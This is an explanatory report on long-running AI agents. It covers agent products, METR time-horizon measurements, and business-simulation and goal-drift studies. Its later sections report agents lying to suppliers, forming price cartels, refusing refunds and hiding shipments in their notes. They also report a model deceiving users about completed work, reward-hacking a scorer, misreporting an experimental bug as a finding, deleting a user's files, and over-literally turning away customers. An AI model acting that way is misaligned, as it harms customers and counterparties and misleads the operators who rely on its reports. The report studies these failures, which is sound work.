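The agent runs for five minutes a day, or 3.5 hours in six weeks. For more than 99% of that period, no instance is running. Between runs, the agent consists of a task file, a log, a timer and permission to pay. A manager who wants to stop it has to cancel the timer or withdraw the permission, because shutting down a running instance only interrupts that morning's work.

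Each morning the scaffold loads the standing instructions, the one-page task file, the last few log entries and whatever has arrived since the previous day. Before finishing, the agent updates the file and the log.

| Day | What the agent reads | What it does | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract and the manager's instructions | Confirms the order | A task file with dates, price and payment limit |
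| 9 | An email moving the first delivery to day 16 | Tells the workshop | The new date |
| 16 | A stock entry for 200 frames and an invoice for £8,000 | Pays the invoice | The payment and its reference |
| 20 | The task file; no new messages | Nothing | "Checked, no change" |
| 28 | A stock entry for 150 frames and an invoice for £6,000 | Asks the manager about the missing 50 | An open question |
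| 29 | The manager's answer | Pays the invoice | The payment and the new total |
| 42 | A stock entry and invoice for the last delivery | Pays and sends a final report | The closed task; it also cancels the timer |

**A duplicated action** could occur if the machine crashes on day 16 just after the bank pays the invoice. The task file would still list the invoice as unpaid on day 17, so the agent would pay another £8,000. The second payment would not trigger an alarm because it is within the agent's limit. Using the invoice number as the payment reference would prevent this if the bank rejects repeated references.

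**A stale note** could cause trouble on day 15. The agent recorded the new delivery date in its task file on day 9, but an older summary of the contract still lists day 14. If the agent finds the summary in a search, it may send the supplier an angry message about a delay the supplier had already explained. The fix is to keep each important fact in one place, with the date and source of the latest change, and to mark older versions as out of date.

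The problem on day 28 comes from **a changed world**. The manager had agreed by telephone to take only 150 frames, and the agent has access to email but not to telephone calls. Its notes accurately record what it read but are still wrong. Asking the manager takes a day but avoids a dispute. An agent told to chase every shortfall would have complained immediately.

Better crash recovery would have helped with the duplicated payment but not with the other two errors. To avoid those, the agent needs to check the stock record, the inbox and sometimes with a person just before any action that is hard to undo. The daily gap makes these checks more important, since a day's news may have arrived since the agent last looked. Cancelling the timer also doesn't cancel the permission to pay, which stays in force after day 42 until somebody withdraws it, unless the manager gave it an end date.

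### Products in late 2026

Several companies now sell or give away agents of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented dots on 29 September 2026 as "always-on" agents. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working towards the user's goal between conversations. Its memory and app connections carry over when the user switches from the ChatGPT app to text messages. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

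The user decides which apps a dot can reach and what it can do without asking. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user recently bought. The dot looks up the shop's policy by itself, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. A dot runs on a cloud computer, so it keeps running when the user closes their laptop. For companies on the Enterprise plan, dots were off by default in September and have been on by default since December.

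The quality of the model matters more when each session depends on notes from the last. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, and according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI had just scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. If such a model kept the task file for the chair frames, it might record a payment it never made, and every later session would start from that entry. It would be much safer to have the scaffold log payments from the bank's confirmations.

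OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a narrower job. Codex Cloud, which OpenAI introduced on the same day as dots, gives each programming task a separate workspace and keeps working while the user's computer is asleep. A reusable environment keeps the project's code, tools and setup. Users can pick up a task from a desktop, a browser or a phone, and companies control access through their workspace settings. A related service, Codex Security Cloud, can scan code on a schedule and check new changes as programmers make them. It investigates problems and prepares fixes without being asked each time, but leaves them for people to review.

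Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with a free tier, in the United States on 8 September 2026. People can ask it for anything from an email to a yearlong exercise plan, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, where files, credentials and scheduled jobs persist. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse can also build its own tools and edit itself, so it may accumulate software as well as notes.

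Meta's engineers assumed that an attacker might take over the agent, Muse, so they split the machine into compartments. Muse works in one compartment and has no access to real passwords. A separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow each action that reaches the internet, and Muse cannot override it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says Muse will check with the user before sending an email or making a purchase, and will keep a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Users can disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something.

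Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks without asking again if the user has already authorised them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports Meta's reasoning that people who must approve every small action may start approving everything by reflex. Users can limit a permission to one transaction or a period of time. That would solve the unresolved problem in the chair-frame example, provided the user remembers to set the limit.

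OpenClaw is open-source software that people can run on their own computers. Its notes and settings persist as files there, and the user can stop it by ending the program or disconnecting the machine. Meta controls Sentinel's access to a user's accounts, but no company does this for OpenClaw, so what OpenClaw may do unasked depends largely on the access and barriers its user sets up. Even specialists can misjudge this. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and Axios reports that it then deleted files from her Mac.

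## How long a task can AI systems complete?

The third step in the argument about persistent agents is that they are becoming able to finish jobs that take people weeks or months. Most of the evidence for this comes from METR, which measures an agent's time horizon, meaning how long a task would take a person if the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. The best models' time horizon grew from under four minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in November 2026. Reanalysis has largely supported this growth, but it is much less clear how far it extends to ordinary work, where no automatic test can show whether the job is done.

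### How METR measures it

METR's main task set, which it used until the autumn of 2026, contains 228 tasks that take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, which involves improving machine-learning systems. Splitting a long task among several workers would not shorten it. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

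METR measures a task's length by timing people who have an average of about five years' experience and get the same instructions as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates the time. The people timed are new to each project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker, so a "two-hour task" may take an established employee much less than two hours.

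An agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. For each model separately, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so it traces an S shape, falling from near 100% to near zero, on a chart where each step along the bottom multiplies the length by the same amount.

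The 50% horizon is simply h, because when t equals h the formula gives one half. For the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then (t ÷ h)^β must equal one quarter, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The slope β determines how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons are. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is six hours when β is 2 and three hours when β is 1. When β is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so the model would fail about one in five tasks that take a person that long.

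Both horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents finish sooner than people partly because they can write a program in one go and need to look up less.

### From minutes to a working week

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a suite expanded from 170 tasks to 228.

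| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

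With the new suite, the measured doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured speed of progress depends somewhat on which tasks evaluators choose.

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the last few figures in the table are probably a little high. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

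When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of that decline.

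The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also varied widely depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Suppose a hypothetical model solves 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks honestly, passes another 20% by cheating, and fails the rest. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 31 hours if cheating counts as success, 8 hours if it counts as failure, and 16 hours if those runs are left out. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as success includes work that an operator would not have received.

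METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. If it continued, models would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2027 and year-long tasks about a year later.

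Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged that they could use none of the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it.

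The difference is probably due to how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a computer can check a program or a proof in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was any good. Work that takes months tends to involve many such choices. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

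### Does the same chance of failure apply throughout a task?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose that every minute of a task, counted in human working time, carries the same risk of an error that ruins it. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

p = 2^(−t ÷ h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would finish half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Under this model, any agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

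Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, for which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. METR's analysis after the March correction implies an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore about 0.1, roughly a third of what the model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18, which is also below the model's prediction. That ratio is somewhat too low, though, because the mistake METR later corrected had pushed 80% horizons down.

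The two curves differ most at the ends, as the table shows with values calculated for a model with a 12-hour horizon. The middle column uses METR's formula with a slope of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
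| 160 hours | 17% | 0.01% |

The bottom row matters a great deal for persistent agents. On METR's curve, an agent would already complete one in six month-long jobs, and an operator could try a job several times. On Ord's curve, it would complete only one in ten thousand. No measurement of this model can show which curve is right at that length, because METR had no tasks nearly that long when it tested the model.

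One pair of numbers is not enough to reject Ord's model. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is low partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve the model's results. That alone brings the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon to between 0.2 and 0.25. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes held at once, the ratio would be about 0.3, close to Ord's figure.

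Results on individual tasks are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the model. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed every attempt on about a third of them, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same risk applied to every task, GPT-5 would have a 50% chance of passing a task right at its horizon, and a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six attempts. Even at the easier end of the range, the chance of six passes would be less than 7%.

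Tasks of the same length differ a lot in whether a given model can do them at all. This explains why the failure rate can appear to fall as a task goes on. The attempts that haven't failed after the first few hours are mostly at tasks that suit the model, much as people who have driven for ten years without an accident tend to be careful drivers. METR tried a Weibull survival curve, which allows the failure rate to change over time, and found that it predicted held-out results about as well as the standard curve.

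If failures were purely bad luck, running the agent again would be a good remedy. But an agent that can't do a task will probably fail on a second attempt too, so it would be better for an operator to find out early whether the agent can do it.

### Few tasks and uncertain times

METR has published some of the strongest criticisms of its own numbers. It regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often enough to double or halve the result. Of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take people eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five, and the rest were estimates. According to Faisal, most human times in the November update are also estimates. This is understandable, since paying several experts to spend a week on each task is expensive.

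A few tasks can change the results considerably. When METR left out the tasks whose statements are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, and the model seems to be especially good at optimisation problems.

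The figures for how long tasks take humans are noisy too. METR finds that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include some that are actually shorter, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's attempt to correct for this suggests a reduction of around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

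These errors affect the level much more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move the horizons themselves up or down by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, because those tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones. The data needed to check this are not public.

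Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In a statistical reanalysis from October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A 30-minute task turned out to be hardly more difficult for an AI than one of about two minutes, while outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

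GPT-4 was at the start of the flat stretch in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past its end two years later, so the chart probably exaggerates how much models improved in between. The same effect can't explain the rise from one hour to 12 hours over the following year, because the line is nearly straight there. Fithian advises evaluators to publish diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as they add longer tasks.

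### Would an employer accept the work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test. METR has long said that agents do worse on messier work, and it has also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on a test. For example, a program may pass all its tests but be too hard to maintain for colleagues to want it.

Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving leading models tasks from its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Their work met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch still counts that as a failure because a manager would have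 rejected or revised every piece of it.

One of the errors would be particularly harmful in a long project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. In a test, a grader marks this down and the error has no further effect, but an agent with a month to work might design its next three experiments around the false finding.

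The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information. However, Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models in November, including those two newer ones, and none met its standard for employees.

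These are a few kinds of work at one research organisation, and the pass mark is high. An agent whose drafts are two-thirds right can save an employee a lot of time, but it can't be trusted to do the job alone, as an unsupervised agent would have to.

### Results from inside the companies

AI developers can also see how well their agents do their own researchers' work. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. This fits METR's results fairly well, including their emphasis on well-defined tasks.

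The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", appeared on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports its finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Results varied widely by the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

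In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these data, and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with popular forecasts. The real-world horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam finds that estimates on METR's scale for comparable models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

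The nine-minute and working-week figures differ in success rate and source as well as setting, so the first doesn't necessarily refute the second. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, which gives far shorter horizons than a lower one would. The longer estimates are converted from scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, not measured by METR.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's two results are consistent with each other. If the success rate is 46% on tasks of around three hours and the slope is 0.6, like that of Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about 14 minutes, close to Naam's figure. Both fit an agent that often succeeds at an afternoon's work but also fails surprisingly often at small jobs. Two hours is still far short of a working week, so there is a gap between benchmark tasks and what researchers at OpenAI ask for.

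Part of that gap may come from the tasks themselves. Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody screens a researcher's everyday requests in this way. Suppose 15% of requests, at every length, can't be done as stated. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. On a curve with the same slope, the impossible requests would cut the 80% horizon to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but only about halve the 50% horizon. The 50% figures are therefore safer for comparing the companies' data with METR's, even though 80% seems closer to what an employer wants.

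Internal data have the opposite problem too. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they presumably hold back those they expect it to fail. The companies also chose what to publish. Even so, the data come from real requests by people who needed the results, which makes them better evidence about unsupervised work than another coding benchmark would be.

### From long tasks to lasting agents

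METR's results support the third step of the argument for well-defined software tasks that involve weeks of work. An agent that completes such a task has kept track of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. This removes a formerly strong reason to think that persistent agents would be harmless, which was that they would lose track of what they were doing after an hour. The evidence is much thinner for work lasting months and for projects where somebody has to decide what is worth doing.

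An agent with a longer horizon does not necessarily spend more time unattended. If it works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours, so an operator who checks its work every evening would see the result the same day. But an operator who used to review an hour's worth of a person's programming each evening would now have a week's worth to read, and may well skim it.

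The agent with the chair frames, by contrast, had no daily task that would have taken a person more than a few minutes, so its time horizon hardly mattered. It needed to avoid mistakes on 42 mornings in a row. If it has a 99% chance of handling each morning correctly, it has a 66% chance of completing the whole contract without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 96%.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. In its tests, models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. For one alternative curve, METR assumes that models fail even the easiest tasks 0.5% of the time, a guess inspired by research on human reliability. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 16% chance of completing one job a day for a year without failing. People make mistakes at similar rates, and businesses survive because customers complain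 or colleagues notice. A persistent agent's success would therefore depend heavily on whether it or someone else caught its errors before later work built on them.

METR's long tasks test some of this, since debugging consists largely of finding and fixing mistakes. But the tasks are self-contained, so the agent doesn't have to deal with outside changes, such as a supplier moving a delivery date, or with agreements people make by phone without telling it. Experiments that leave an agent in charge of a business for months come closer to testing this.

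A time horizon also gives little information about an agent's goals. A model that finishes a week-long programming task has worked towards a goal that somebody else set, and the final test checks the program, not what the model would have done with another week. Two models could both score a 40-hour horizon on METR's measure even if one stops when the tests pass and the other goes on to look for more work. Whether training on long tasks makes the second kind of model more likely depends on how goals form.

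## Do agents left running stay coherent and keep their goal?

An agent that runs for months could lose track of its work, or it could competently pursue a goal its operator never gave it. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving understanding of the goal and plan, so that it doesn't forget commitments or contradict itself. In early 2025, agents often became incoherent within weeks of simulated time. The best models of late 2026 get through a simulated year with no visible decline, though agents still lose money in most real businesses. Newer models also keep to an assigned goal much better under pressure, but many depart from that goal when they take over the work of a weaker model that had already drifted from it.

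### A vending machine in early 2025

The best-known test of coherence is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. *Vending-Bench* gave each agent $500, a machine that cost $2 a day to operate, and tools for emailing suppliers, setting prices and moving stock. The agent had to find out what sells, order it, wait for the delivery, fill the machine and collect the cash, and no single step was difficult. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of database. It worked without human help for up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time.

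Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, though it sold nothing in one of them. One person who tried the task for five hours reached only $844 but kept selling until the end, while every model stopped selling, on average, before its run was over.

An early mistake could ruin the rest of a run. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model tried and failed to fill the machine with an order that had not yet arrived. It had also misread the rules and concluded after ten days without sales that the business had failed. It emailed an executive team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

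A shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain these breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when its context window filled up. Sonnet also wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never read them. Checking the stock list before each attempt to fill the machine might have saved the 18-day run, but more room for notes probably wouldn't have.

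### A simulated year in 2026

Andon Labs has since made the job harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may overcharge or try to swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Each agent works for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515, nearly twice the $8,018 of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the start of 2026. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, every model's activity had dropped significantly after about 120 days. Some of the improvement may come from the better note and reminder tools that Andon Labs also gave the agents.

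Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra makes. The best agents' performance doesn't decline over the year, so the gap is probably due more to business skill, such as finding cheaper suppliers, than to losing track of the work.

A simulated year tests an agent on thousands of decisions in a row, but it leaves out some problems that come up over a real year, such as a software change halfway through.

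Running a bigger business also seems to expose weaknesses that don't show up with a single machine. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put one agent in charge of 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. The agent started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. Orders took three days to reach the warehouse, and sending someone to a machine cost 35 yuan, so the agent had to plan ahead and avoid wasted visits. Four of the five models did worse than a fixed set of stock-control rules.

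The agents could keep a notebook that survived every compaction of their history. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that the agents had trouble using their observations to improve their policies and put too much money into stock. The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which might have done better. Simple rules are hard to match on consistency, because a program applies them as consistently on day 180 as on day 1.

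### Agents that keep to their goal too closely

Under the instructions in Vending-Bench 2, only the agent's bank balance counts. Several recent models have followed these instructions at the expense of everyone they dealt with. The table combines scores and conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location.

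| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

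Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

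These agents all kept pursuing the goal as written, but without the honesty that most operators would have taken for granted. The model with the highest score didn't lie, so dishonesty wasn't necessary to do well.

Grok 4.7's behaviour is the most worrying for a persistent agent, because it added a policy of hiding duplicate shipments to its own notes. Unlike a lie in one email, which affects one deal, a policy in the notes can affect every later session, even if a more honest model is running.

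Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, came only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model knew it was in a test and remembered details of the original paper. It treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and customers' complaints as part of the test. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the test does contain dishonest suppliers. But a model that doubts its customers are real may behave quite differently in an actual shop, for better or worse.

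### Real shops and open-ended projects

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could research suppliers and manage stock but lost money through an accumulation of mistakes and discounts that customers talked it into. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost. At one point it told people it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

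In the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models, rewrote the instructions, added tools and gave additional agents roles such as chief executive. The shop did better, but IntuitionLabs points out that Anthropic made these changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software and instructions around them.

Andon Labs was also placing machines elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven, which had used six models, served more than 500 people and brought in over $14,000 in revenue, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

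Customers could still break an agent deliberately. In the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the venture began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters had manipulated the kiosk agent into giving away its entire stock. The 2025 vending test did not include this kind of manipulation because its simulated customers responded only to things like price and weather.

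The AI Village, a project of the non-profit organisation Sage, gives agents open-ended projects. In April 2025, it gave four agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, a computer each and a shared group chat, and told them to raise money for a charity of their choice. They worked for a few hours a day for about a month and raised roughly $2,000. In a later project, the agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park, and about twenty people came.

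The agents lost a lot of time to ordinary software tasks, such as sharing a document, and to things that one of them had made up, including a contact list that did not exist. Visitors to the website could offer advice in the chat during the fundraising, and a person helped host the gathering, so it is hard to say how much the agents would have achieved without help or without an audience that wanted them to succeed.

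These 2025 results are out of date because the models involved are several generations old. In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. Two weeks later, business was booming, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though curiosity alone could fill a café for that long. The September report on Slashdot describes an AI-run Andon Labs shop in San Francisco with no customers and rapidly growing losses.

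The most recent test used current models and real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses that agents invented and ran, from same-day funeral programmes to messages from Santa, and all of them lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. The agents could start subagents but were supposed to work without human help.

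GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, although it made no sales. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business. It filed fewer requests for help than the others but entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have.

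Few people would profit in the first three days of a business either, so the losses are weak evidence about what agents could do in a year. The sales figures are a reason for caution about simulations, though, because the model that came twelfth in Vending-Bench 2 made nearly all the sales here.

### Putting a goal under pressure

Running a business is a poor test of whether an agent would keep a goal that other people wanted it to drop, because the agent's instructions and surroundings both favour making money. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with an agent that managed a simulated investment fund, one quarter at a time. The agent was given a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. It then received news articles about rival funds doing better and complaints from clients about poor returns, which pushed against that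 goal, but nobody directly told it to change the goal.

The drift score compares an agent's investments under pressure with its investments when left alone. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that fitted its goal when left alone, but only 60% under pressure, would score 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. Arike and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 20 times.

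All four models drifted over 30 quarters when their instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Emails that appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for instance by mentioning people whose pensions were in the fund, had more effect than blunt demands. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the agent's only one and that it should ignore the competing goal.

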